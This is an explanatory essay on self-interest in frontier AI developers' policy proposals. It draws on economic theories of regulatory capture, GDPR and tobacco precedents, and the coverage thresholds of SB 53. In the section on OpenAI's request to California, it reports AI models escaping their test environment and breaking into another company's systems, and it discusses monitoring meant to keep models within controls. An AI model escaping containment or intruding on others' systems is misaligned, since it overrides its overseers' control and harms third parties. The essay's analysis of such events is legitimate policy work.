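# Self-interest in frontier AI developers' policy proposals and how to read them

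## What frontier developers have proposed and why their motives are questioned

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. The main American ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have published proposals for how governments should regulate such models. The earliest were a few sentences of Senate testimony; by late 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft bill. The proposed rules would apply mainly, sometimes only, to the few companies at the frontier, including OpenAI and Anthropic themselves. Supporters take this as a sign of good faith. Critics suspect that rules written by the largest companies will end up protecting them, even where the rules also bind them.

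### The terms of the debate

A coverage threshold determines who must follow a rule. Lawmakers can base it on the computing used to train a model, a company's revenue or research spending, or what the model can do. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for example, would apply its rules only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations), and only if the company's AI revenue or research spending exceeds a set level.

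A tiered obligation is a duty that applies only above a set threshold, or grows heavier above it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for a federal law, includes a tiered obligation. Frontier companies would publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they look for severe risks and what they do about them, but only the large ones would have to hire an outside auditor every year.

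That yearly check is a compliance audit, in which an outsider establishes whether the company did what its own safety framework, or the law, requires. If a developer has promised to test each new model for its usefulness in making biological weapons, the auditor looks for evidence that the tests took place. A technical evaluation tests what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. For example, an evaluator might test whether a model can copy itself out of the developer's computers. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates frontier models. The two checks can give different results, because a company whose framework promises very little could pass its audit with a dangerous model.

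OpenAI wants Congress to adopt a national framework and then preempt (override) state laws aimed at the same risks. Those would presumably include California's SB 53, which already sets safety rules for frontier developers.

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the companies, described one form of it, in which the government appears to act, little gets safer, and the burden is so heavy that only big companies can bear it (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*). A rule that profits the company that proposed it is not capture if it also gives the public what it needs.

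### The proposals in order

- May 2023: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and to revoke licenses where necessary. He would add mandatory safety tests and independent audits.
- July 2025: In Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), the company proposed that the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and a summary of each model's test results. Developers would certify their own compliance, and lying about it would break the law.
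- June 2, 2026: OpenAI issued its blueprint for a federal framework, with yearly compliance audits, preemption, and a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not stop its release.
- June 2026: Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, which would give the government legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments and require independent evaluation. Congress should preempt state law, on this plan, only by passing a federal law at least as strong as the framework.
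- September 9, 2026: Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, set out OpenAI's case for mandatory national requirements on a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, also endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse.
- October 16, 2026: Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill among US lawmakers. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the federal government could block a model with a judge's approval, and the bill would override certain state laws.

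The companies' demands have not grown steadily stricter. Altman's license, the strongest measure in the early proposals, dropped out of the discussion. Fortune (2025) called his May 2025 Senate testimony "worlds away" from his testimony two years before, though it noted that the later hearing had a different focus. The two companies also disagreed, within the same month of 2026, about whether a government body should be able to stop a release. It is therefore more useful to assess each plan separately than to generalize about what "the labs" want.

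The concern for small companies has been more constant. Altman told the senators in 2023 that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and warned against burdens that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't." The same senator then put the same question to Marcus, who said he agreed with everything Altman had said and gave his description of regulatory capture. The best-known objection to company-written rules was therefore raised alongside the first of these plans, partly by Altman himself. Anthropic included an exemption for smaller developers in its 2025 proposal and invited startups to comment on where the line should fall. Lehane also warned against "entrenching incumbents." These statements don't prevent the danger they describe, and a company that wanted to shut out small rivals would have good reason to make them too.

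### The exchange of October 2025

The suspicion became a public quarrel over a speech by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. He gave it at a conference in Berkeley and published it in his newsletter on October 13, 2025, as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). Clark likened the public to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark are real creatures. He wrote that he was "deeply afraid" because AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, newer models behave as though they know what they are, and such systems had begun to write parts of the code for their successors. His practical request was modest by comparison. He wanted people to tell the companies what worried them and then make the companies disclose more. "Force us to share economic data," he wrote, along with data on mental health and details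 of misaligned systems.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist then serving as the White House's AI adviser, replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." In the same post, he held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). In a later post, reported by 404 Media, he said that his real objection was to AI regulation pursued through Democratic-led states and had little to do with Anthropic's research.

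Clark called the attack "perplexing," as The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* relates, and said that his company and the administration were "extremely lined up" in many areas. The fuller answer came a week later from Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, made four points that bear on the charge:

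- SB 53, the California bill that Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic itself had proposed an early version of the exemption.
- Tens of thousands of startups are Anthropic's customers, so that damaging them "makes no sense for us."
- The company would rather have one federal standard than a patchwork of state laws, and turned to California because Congress was too slow.
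- It had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell its services to companies under Chinese government control.

Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had defended Anthropic, and that Sacks denied singling the company out.

Sacks's two sentences make an accusation without arguing for it, but there is a good argument for it, based partly on Clark's own speech. Clark observed that a public conversation about AI makes far more drastic policy possible than a private one does, and that a crisis gives politicians cover for ambitious measures. He expected a crisis and wanted policy ideas ready for it. Because Clark heads policy at a company that drafts such ideas, his remarks can be read as a plan to alarm the public and then supply the law. The company also has lawyers and safety staff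 that a new entrant lacks, and each state that copies California adds its own paperwork. On this view, an exemption in one bill does little to answer the accusation. Sacks complained of a "frenzy" of state laws, and an exempt startup still has to work out, in every state, that it is exempt. It may also hope to grow too large to qualify for the exemption.

The defense rests on more than claims of good intentions. Sacks named startups as the victims, but by Amodei's account the law exempts every company below its revenue threshold. It does apply to Anthropic, whose sales were by then running at $7 billion a year. If rules like SB 53 clearly favored large developers, the others should have welcomed them, but Nolan noted that Anthropic was the only major lab to back the bill. Clark's passage about crises can also be read innocently, as a political forecast, since he then asks the public to impose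 duties on his own employer.

Amodei's strongest point is the exemption, because anyone can check it against the text of the law. His point about customers applies to startups that build products on Claude, but not to startups that train competing models, which are the kind a regulatory moat would keep out. (A regulatory moat is a legal requirement that protects established companies because rivals find it harder to meet.) The forgone Chinese revenue is a cost, though Amodei put no figure on it. It may be evidence of the company's character, but it is almost no evidence about SB 53, because it concerns a different policy.

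Both men had a commercial interest. Sacks's profession makes its money from startups, and Clark's employer sells the systems he described as frightening and astonishingly capable. Clark suggested in the speech that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI is just a tool, and Sacks made the same kind of charge against him a day later. If a commercial motive were enough to refute a claim, it would refute both men's claims and leave the reader with no view of SB 53.

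### Sincerity, gain and merit

Sacks's post combines three questions. "Fear-mongering" is about whether Clark and Amodei believe what they say about the danger. "Regulatory capture strategy" is about whether Anthropic profits from the rules it supports. The damage to startups is part of the third question, whether the rules are good, which depends on what they achieve and the burdens they place on everyone. People who argue about AI policy tend to answer one of these questions and act as though they had answered all three.

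Whether an advocate is sincere, whether she stands to profit and whether her proposal is good are separate questions, as a hypothetical case from outside AI shows. Suppose the founder of an elevator company loses her brother in a shaft accident and spends the next ten years campaigning for a law requiring emergency brakes in every elevator. She is sincere, but she also stands to grow rich because her company holds the patent on the best brake. Whether the law is good depends on whether the brakes stop falling elevators at a reasonable cost, which an engineer can determine without meeting her. The brakes would work just as well if she cared only about the patent. If she were sincere and had no patent, but the brake tended to jam and trap people during fires, the law would be bad even though she gained nothing from it.

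The kind of evidence available also differs across the three questions. Outsiders have mostly impressions to go on when judging sincerity. A Semafor journalist with long experience of corporate talk concluded in the week of the quarrel that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and that there was a real philosophical divide about the nature of the technology. He may well be right, and his opinion is worth more than a stranger's guess, but it answers only part of the case against Anthropic, because sincere people can favor rules that enrich them and may find such rules easier to believe in. Gain is easier to assess because it depends on costs, competitors and the wording of the law. A company can gain from a rule that binds it when the rule costs its rivals more.

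The merits of SB 53 got the least attention in October 2025. Sacks's post did not mention what SB 53 requires. Amodei did say that it makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols, but he wrote mostly about who was exempt and hardly at all about whether publication makes anyone safer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) considers OpenAI's 2026 blueprint on its merits. Its reviewer remarks that most people who responded to the blueprint asked why OpenAI had written it, and prefers to ask what would make it work. The review finds that the plan's most important requirements, including outside audits, rely on testing methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. If Congress preempted state law before those existed, there could be a period with neither state rules nor working federal ones. That objection would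 hold no matter who had written the blueprint.

It is still useful to know a developer's motives. Few readers can check every clause of a long technical plan, but if they know where the developer stands to gain, they can check those clauses first. Motive also matters for claims that nobody outside the company can verify, such as what an unreleased model can do. Readers have little except the developer's word for these claims, and the developer's interest is a fair reason to give that word less weight.

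Judging a plan in this way takes five steps. The first is to find out who is bound by the coverage thresholds and who is exempt. The second is to check who carries out the audits, who pays for them and what the public gets to see. The third is to read the terms attached to the safety rules, especially preemption, since a company may want those terms more than the rules themselves. The fourth is to compare the plan with the company's record, especially what it has lobbied for and against when a real bill was under consideration. The fifth is to settle on a discount, which is how much less weight a reader gives a claim because its author gains if people believe it.

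## How a company can gain from rules that bind it

A rule that costs a company money can still leave it richer if it costs rivals more or keeps new ones from appearing. Economists worked out most of the reasoning between 1971 and 1983, using trucks, oil refineries and cloth as examples. Their work helps readers examine a policy proposal, because each way of gaining depends on particular clauses that anyone can look for. It can't show whether Altman or Amodei means what he says.

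### Why an industry might want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler claimed that industries as a rule acquire the regulation they live under, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He thought an industry could want four things from government: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, action against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) and help in fixing prices. American oil refiners had obtained import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the refiners just as well. Stigler's explanation was that a cash subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share of it, while a restriction keeps the benefit for the firms already in the industry.

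His evidence was mostly about entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for interstate licenses while the number of licensed carriers declined. He also looked at the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to them. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where railroads faced less of a threat from trucks because the average rail haul was long. Those three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel ones. Texas and Louisiana favored the railroads more openly, limiting trucks to 7,000 pounds if they competed with the railroad by serving two or more of its stations, but allowing 14,000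 if they served only one.

Small firms did surprisingly well under some of these arrangements. Under the original oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler thought this was typical, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. By his reasoning, large developers could have wanted an AI law for their own benefit even if it exempts small developers, since the exemption may be a concession they had to make to get the law passed.

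Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though people now associate it with him. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman has offered a milder version of Stigler's theory, summarized in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). In his version, a rule can benefit the public on balance and still favor large firms. Drug companies must prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective, and big companies can bear the expense far better than small ones. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their cost led many smaller banks to leave the business. Peltzman's version is more useful for AI policy because it doesn't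 require assuming that the rules are a sham.

Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) explains how a burden can turn into a profit, which Stigler had said less about. It describes an industry where one dominant firm sets the price and a fringe of small competitors follows it. The dominant firm does better to raise its rivals' costs than to try to drive them out by selling at a loss. Selling at a loss is expensive and may not work, while raising rivals' costs is profitable at once, whether or not they leave. In one of the paper's examples, a mandatory product standard might shut out rivals and cost the dominant firm almost nothing.

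Suppose a new standard adds $10 to a small firm's cost of making one more unit and $3 to the dominant firm's average cost. The small firms cut production and the market price goes up. If customers have nowhere else to go, it goes up by nearly $10, and the dominant firm is almost $7 better off on each unit. If customers can easily do without the product, the price might rise by only $2, and the dominant firm loses $1 on each unit. In symbols, the dominant firm is sure to gain if

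k × ΔMC > ΔAC

where ΔMC is the rise in the small firms' cost of one more unit, ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, and k is a fraction between 0 and 1 that shrinks as customers become readier to leave. Whether a costly rule pays therefore depends on the customers as well as on the competitors.

Bruce Yandle added a political explanation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). He had gone to Washington in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics, but found that industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules and sometimes feared that he would succeed in removing them. He explained this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on principle, and bootleggers support them because they get the Sunday trade. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass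 the law, and they needn't know or like the bootleggers. Yandle later called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory fits frontier AI imperfectly. A Sunday closing law doesn't restrict bootleggers, who are breaking the law anyway, whereas the AI plans bind the companies that propose them. An older case that Yandle mentions in passing is a closer match. The weavers of thirteenth-century London obtained a clause in Magna Carta that required all cloth in the realm to have the dimensions of London cloth. The rule bound the weavers too, but they already made cloth to that size. AI also differs from the Sunday closing case because one company may be both Baptist and bootlegger, with staff who fear the technology and investors who would benefit from the protection.

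### Six ways to gain

A fixed compliance cost stays about the same whatever the size of the company. A developer with a thousand customers may need nearly as many lawyers and engineers to write a safety framework as a developer with a hundred million, but the larger company spreads the cost over more sales.

Barriers to entry keep competitors out by requiring permission rather than by raising costs. If a developer needs a license before it can sell, an established company can point to its record while a newcomer waits. A wait of a few months matters because models go out of date almost as quickly. Altman's 2023 proposal to license the most capable systems would have created such a barrier, whatever he intended.

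A rule can also exclude cheaper or foreign rivals without naming them. Suppose a law required developers to watch for misuse and cut off the users responsible. OpenAI can do this with ChatGPT, which runs on computers under its control. The developer of an open-weight model can't, because anyone can download the model's trained parameters and run or modify them without the developer knowing. Such a law might be sensible, but it would also remove some of OpenAI's cheapest competition.

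A company can also gain by trading many strict rules for one weak rule. A company that faces different laws in different states may welcome a federal law because one set of paperwork costs less than fifty. OpenAI (2025) made that case to California's governor, warning of a "patchwork" drawn from some 1,000 state bills. This is not improper if the single rule is as good as those it replaces, but often it isn't. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, recount how Congress first required health warnings on cigarette packs in 1965. In return, the tobacco companies got a ban on state and local controls over cigarette advertising. The warnings also gave them a defense in court against smokers who sued. In 2009, the United States still had the weakest cigarette warnings in the world.

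Public trust raises demand, and the companies say so openly. Lehane described strong safeguards as part of the infrastructure needed for widespread adoption, and OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, a newsletter from August 2026, lists "helping more people use AI" among the benefits of models that people can trust. A bank that would hesitate to give an AI model access to its accounts might agree if the law required an outside check. The company's gain harms nobody if the check is good, but the company would gain the same customers from a poor one.

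The last channel is a restraint that binds every firm but that none would accept alone. A developer that spends heavily on safeguards, or holds back a model for more testing, may lose customers to one that doesn't, but it might willingly do either if the law made everyone do the same. A Google DeepMind employee made this point to Business Insider after the security incidents of summer 2026, asking whether anyone thought that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily (quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Proposals to slow frontier development, like many pollution laws, rest largely on this reasoning.

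A common restraint can also work like a cartel. In 1970, cigarette companies cooperated with health advocates to end cigarette advertising on American television and radio. Broadcasters that carried the advertisements had also been obliged to carry free anti-smoking messages, which, according to Glantz and colleagues, affected viewers more than the advertisements did. The obligation ended with the advertisements, and the companies moved their marketing elsewhere. A company that had withdrawn on its own would have given up its advertisements while the anti-smoking messages stayed on the air. Salop and Scheffman show that even a rule that raises every firm's costs equally can increase an industry's profits, if something keeps newcomers out and customers are reluctant to leave, so that the price can rise by more than the average cost.

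Each channel leaves different traces in the text of a plan.

| Channel | What the plan would contain |
|---|---|
| Fixed compliance costs | Expensive duties of the same size for every developer, with no exemption or a very low coverage threshold |
| Barriers to entry | A license or approval before release, with easier terms for models already on sale |
| Exclusion of cheaper or foreign rivals | Duties that only the operator of a closed model can carry out, or limits on hosting or buying foreign models |
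| One weak rule replacing many strict ones | Preemption that starts at once, and federal duties that are lighter or start later |
| Public trust | A certificate or audit result that companies may advertise, with few requirements for how searching the audit must be |
| Common restraint | The same limit on all the leading developers, and permission for them to coordinate |

Most of these clauses could also appear in a plan that someone drafted purely for the public good.

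### The same bill for companies of different sizes

The fixed-cost argument is easiest to see under a flat rule with no exemption. Suppose every developer must maintain the same framework, monitoring staff and yearly audit, at a hypothetical cost of $30 million a year.

| Yearly revenue | Assumed yearly cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $30 million | 0.075% |
| $600 million | $30 million | 5% |
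| $50 million | $30 million | 60% |

The largest company would hardly notice. The middle one would have to give up something it wanted, perhaps a team of researchers. The smallest would probably close, or never find investors.

The rule pays for itself if it protects $30 million of the largest company's profit. If we also assume that half of each extra dollar of sales is profit, the company would need to keep $60 million of sales that would otherwise have gone to rivals, or 0.15% of its revenue. The moat argument appeals to people who know business because the rule costs the company so little compared with what it might protect.

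A weakness in this argument is that a flat yearly bill doesn't change what it costs a rival to serve one more customer, so it doesn't push up prices in the way Salop and Scheffman mainly had in mind. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, observe that the older literature concentrated on costs that vary with output. A flat bill helps the large company only by making rivals close or stay out, and only if those rivals would have taken business from it. Most companies with $50 million in revenue were never going to threaten one with $40 billion, so the large company benefits only from losing the few rivals that might have.

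Real compliance costs could be well above or below $30 million. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who estimated that OpenAI had spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing alone to investigate a single security incident. That estimate gives only a rough sense of scale, because it concerns an emergency and not a yearly duty.

### OpenAI's request to California

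In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of this triggered SB 53's rules on reporting serious incidents. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to widen the law, which it had not supported until the governor signed it. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the request, which has two parts:

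- Developers would have to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information.
- Developers would have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout the development of a model, so that the model could not get around the company's own controls.

Three days earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had described the burden of the company's own safeguards. It reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" and substantial engineering work. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing that the monitored model uses, with wide variation between tasks.

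Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that the rules OpenAI requested could create a regulatory moat around established companies. He said that staff, technology, policies and review committees all slow development, and that smaller developers would feel this most. OpenAI had described the same mechanism a year earlier, when it was asking for fewer state requirements: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." But Kimura also said that increasingly advanced models may need these protections, and that both statements could be true. He has an interest of his own, because developers who suddenly had to monitor their models might well become his company's customers, and this would incline him to favor the rule.

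His argument depends on the wider rules eventually applying to more companies than SB 53 covers now, as Quiroz-Gutierrez states plainly. Otherwise, the costs would not reach small developers. OpenAI did not ask for that expansion. If the law's revenue threshold stayed at $500 million, the startup in the table above would face none of these costs, while the company with $600 million would have grounds to complain.

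The two costs also affect small developers differently. Secure test environments take a good deal of engineering however small the company is, so their cost is largely fixed. Monitoring at 20% of the computing grows with the amount of training, so a developer that trains with a tenth of OpenAI's computing would pay about a tenth as much for it. Monitoring still isn't cheap, but it protects large developers from smaller competitors much less than a flat fee would.

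The moat argument is stronger when applied to large rivals instead of startups. OpenAI had already decided to monitor its training runs, so a law requiring it would add little to OpenAI's costs, while a large competitor that had not yet done the work would bear the full cost. OpenAI would then be in the same position as the London weavers. The size of this advantage depends on how far behind the competitors are, and Anthropic and Meta, which disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, had strong reasons to build the same safeguards anyway.

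The timing slightly weakens all of these readings. California's legislature was in the last days of its session, and The Next Web noted that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. A request with little chance of becoming law soon can't raise anyone's costs soon, but it can improve a company's reputation immediately, and OpenAI had just had a very bad month. Wanting public trust therefore explains the request at least as well as wanting to keep out competitors. So does the simplest explanation, that OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems and it wanted a rule against that.

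### A lead of about four months

The companies have a lot of business to protect from cheaper competitors. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 Mozilla report that estimated the leading closed American models were just over four months ahead of their open-weight competitors. Mozilla promotes open-source software and may be inclined to see the gap as small, but the exact number matters less than the companies' commercial position. A customer who can wait four months can have a similar model, run it on its own computers and pay less. Many of the open-weight models come from China.

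Max von Thun, the European director of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, thinks the conflict of interest lies here. OpenAI and Anthropic are spending enormous sums and hope to raise more from the public, yet in his view they "don't have huge moats," however many users they have. A company with little protection from competitors has more reason to want rules that keep them out. Von Thun fears that governments will let the companies form a "safety cartel," in which the firms that build the models also decide what risk is acceptable and who may compete. He objects to the companies writing the rules, but he doesn't conclude that the danger is invented. He believes many of their views on safety are sincere, and he speaks well of the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and report serious incidents.

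The same four months can also support an argument about safety. Lehane told the Guardian that open models only months behind the closed frontier create the threat of persistent AI attacks, and that defenders will need superior models to fend off those attacks. Anyone who accepts this has reason both to worry about open-weight models and to buy from OpenAI. Lehane later denied that he wanted to restrict open-weight models, writing that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name," and said that most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier.

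The August request gives von Thun's theory little support. California probably couldn't monitor a training run in China, so the wider rule would mostly burden American companies, including OpenAI's closed competitors, and leave the cheapest rivals unaffected. It could weaken OpenAI's position, because customers who dislike higher prices or slower releases could switch to those rivals. In Salop and Scheffman's terms, a short lead over cheap substitutes makes k small. A company that wanted protection from open-weight models would need a different rule, perhaps one that made cloud companies liable for hosting them or barred businesses from using foreign models. Von Thun's argument would apply much more strongly to a plan that included such a clause.

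### Two cases from other industries

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that regulators began to enforce on May 25, 2018, shows unusually clearly how a costly rule affects a market. Websites depend on outside vendors for services such as advertising, audience measurement and hosting, and researchers can record which vendors a visitor's browser contacts. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) followed more than 27,000 popular sites through 2018, browsing them as if from France.

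| Change since before enforcement | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of vendors, all types | down 15% | back to the earlier level |
| Market concentration, all types | up 17% | back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | down 24% | down 6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | up 25.3% | up 6.3% |

Sites dropped vendors, starting with the small ones. Facebook and Google accounted for most of the rise in concentration, which measures how far a market's business lies in a few hands. Three quarters of the fall in vendor use came within two days of the enforcement deadline, so the law very probably caused it. The long-run figures are less certain because the market was growing anyway and the researchers had no clean comparison group to show what would have happened without the law. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020,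 and sites may have relaxed when they noticed. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose.

This partly supports the theory. Large companies can gain from a rule that binds them, but here most of the gain faded within seven months, and nobody measured whether Google or Facebook raised prices. Johnson and colleagues studied who gained from the GDPR, not who had asked for it, so the case can't show that either company wanted the law.

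Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites kept large vendors partly because these offered a better product or looked like the safer legal choice. If business customers choose AI suppliers in the same way, a large developer with a published audit could win business from a small one that the law exempts. The small developer would avoid the cost of an audit but would have no audit to show customers.

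Tobacco is a better test of motive, because Philip Morris supported the law that regulated it. In June 2009, Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco products. The agency could order companies to reduce nicotine, though not to zero, and the law banned many flavorings and required large graphic warnings. These were real burdens. Glantz and colleagues, two of whom worked at a university center for tobacco research, argued a month later that the company stood to gain anyway, and nearly all of their reasons match one of the channels:

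- Philip Morris was the market leader, and a law that tended to keep the market as it was would favor the leader even if the law were perfect for public health.
- Products on sale by February 15, 2007, were exempt from the approval that new products needed.
- Federal rules preempted state standards for the products themselves, though the law gave states back their power over tobacco marketing.
- The company could present itself as "FDA regulated." It had begun an 11-year plan to restore its reputation in 1996.
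- Three of the 12 seats on the scientific advisory committee went to the industry, without votes.

The case against Philip Morris draws on company documents that lawsuits had forced into the open. They show that it planned for FDA legislation for well over a decade. It was less welcoming to rules it had not chosen. *Hiding in the Shadows* describes how, when Massachusetts proposed requiring tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients, Philip Morris worked through trade associations and other businesses to create an appearance of broad local opposition.

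Glantz and colleagues wrote before the law's effects were known, so their article is good evidence of what Philip Morris hoped to gain but weak evidence of what it got. They also conceded that the law had many strengths, and most health groups had supported it. A critic who looked only at the company's motives would have opposed the graphic warnings too. The better response was to keep the warnings and fight the exemption for existing products, which is roughly what Glantz and colleagues wanted the health groups to do.

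The comparison with AI is limited because nobody has internal documents from OpenAI or Anthropic to match the millions of pages from the tobacco companies, and a federal court had already found that Philip Morris deceived the public about its products. But an AI plan would deserve the same suspicion if it exempted existing models from review, preempted stricter state rules and gave the companies seats on the body that advised the regulator.

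### When the moat argument fails

The usual argument is that rules help large companies by burdening startups with paperwork, and it fails when small firms are exempt. A company can still gain from a plan that exempts every startup, because the plan can preempt strict state laws or give the company a credential that customers will pay for.

The argument also fails when the companies bound by a rule are about the same size. If four developers each earn $40 billion and each pay $30 million to comply, none of them gains on the others. They might all gain by passing the cost on to customers, but only if customers can't switch to a cheaper supplier, and many can, because open-weight models are four months behind. A rule that binds only the largest developers may therefore cost them money and benefit their smaller rivals.

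The case that companies support regulation to keep out competitors is weaker still when most of the industry is lobbying for less of it. Companies that expected rules to protect them would presumably ask for strict ones. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them, and Anthropic was the only major developer to back the bill. The others evidently thought the stricter version would hurt them more than it would protect them. Anthropic may still have acted out of self-interest, because a rule can hurt an industry as a whole and still help the company best prepared for it. An industry may also be acting out of self-interest when it fights a strict bill and then embraces the mild one that replaces it, much as the tobacco companies did in 1965.

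## Step one: find out whom the thresholds cover and whom they spare

Whether small developers have to obey a safety rule usually depends on a few lines in a bill's definitions, and even professionals misread them. For example, Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a law firm's note on SB 53, describes the law as applying to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules, also treats smaller developers as exempt from SB 53.

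The definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, create two groups. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, correctly reports that both groups have duties and the large developers have more. So the exemption Amodei cited in Anthropic's defense in October 2025 is only partial.

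The duties of developers below a threshold can be very light. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents, normally within 72 hours, and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to write a safety framework, and the civil penalty clause mentions only large developers.

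### How to take a scope clause apart

A reader can start with what the threshold measures. Training compute is a very rough proxy for a model's capability. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that no research finding ties catastrophic danger to 10²⁶ FLOP in particular. Revenue shows whether a company can afford lawyers and auditors, but almost nothing about what its models can do. Research spending gives some indication of both. A capability threshold comes closest to what people are worried about, but someone has to test the model before anyone knows whether the rule applies.

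The wording of a financial threshold matters as much as the figure. "Gross revenue" includes whatever a company earns from groceries or phones, while "AI-derived revenue" doesn't. A threshold may also cover the past year or the past three.

The next thing to check is whether the tests are joined by "and" or "or." If a duty applies only to companies that meet a revenue test *and* a spending test, a company that misses either one is exempt. If the tests are joined by "or," meeting one is enough to be covered. Changing that one word can affect who is covered more than doubling the dollar figure would.

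Without a rule about affiliates, a large company could stay under a revenue threshold by putting its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales. SB 53 counts the developer's revenue together with that of any person directly or indirectly "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" it. Steptoe suggests that this could include major investors, but the test is control, so an investor with a minority stake and no power to run the company probably wouldn't count.

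The bill now before Congress is worded differently. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on July 23, and the House sent it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill's definition of an affiliate covers an entity that controls another "through an intermediary" and omits the words "directly or indirectly." Read literally, the definition leaves out a parent company that owns an AI laboratory directly. A conglomerate's lawyers would notice the gap, though it looks like a drafting error that a committee could easily fix.

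Finally, it helps to know who can change the thresholds, and in which direction. In California, only the Legislature can. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027. It has to consider whether developers could tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders could check. Outsiders often can't, because developers rarely publish their training compute and private companies don't have to publish their revenue.

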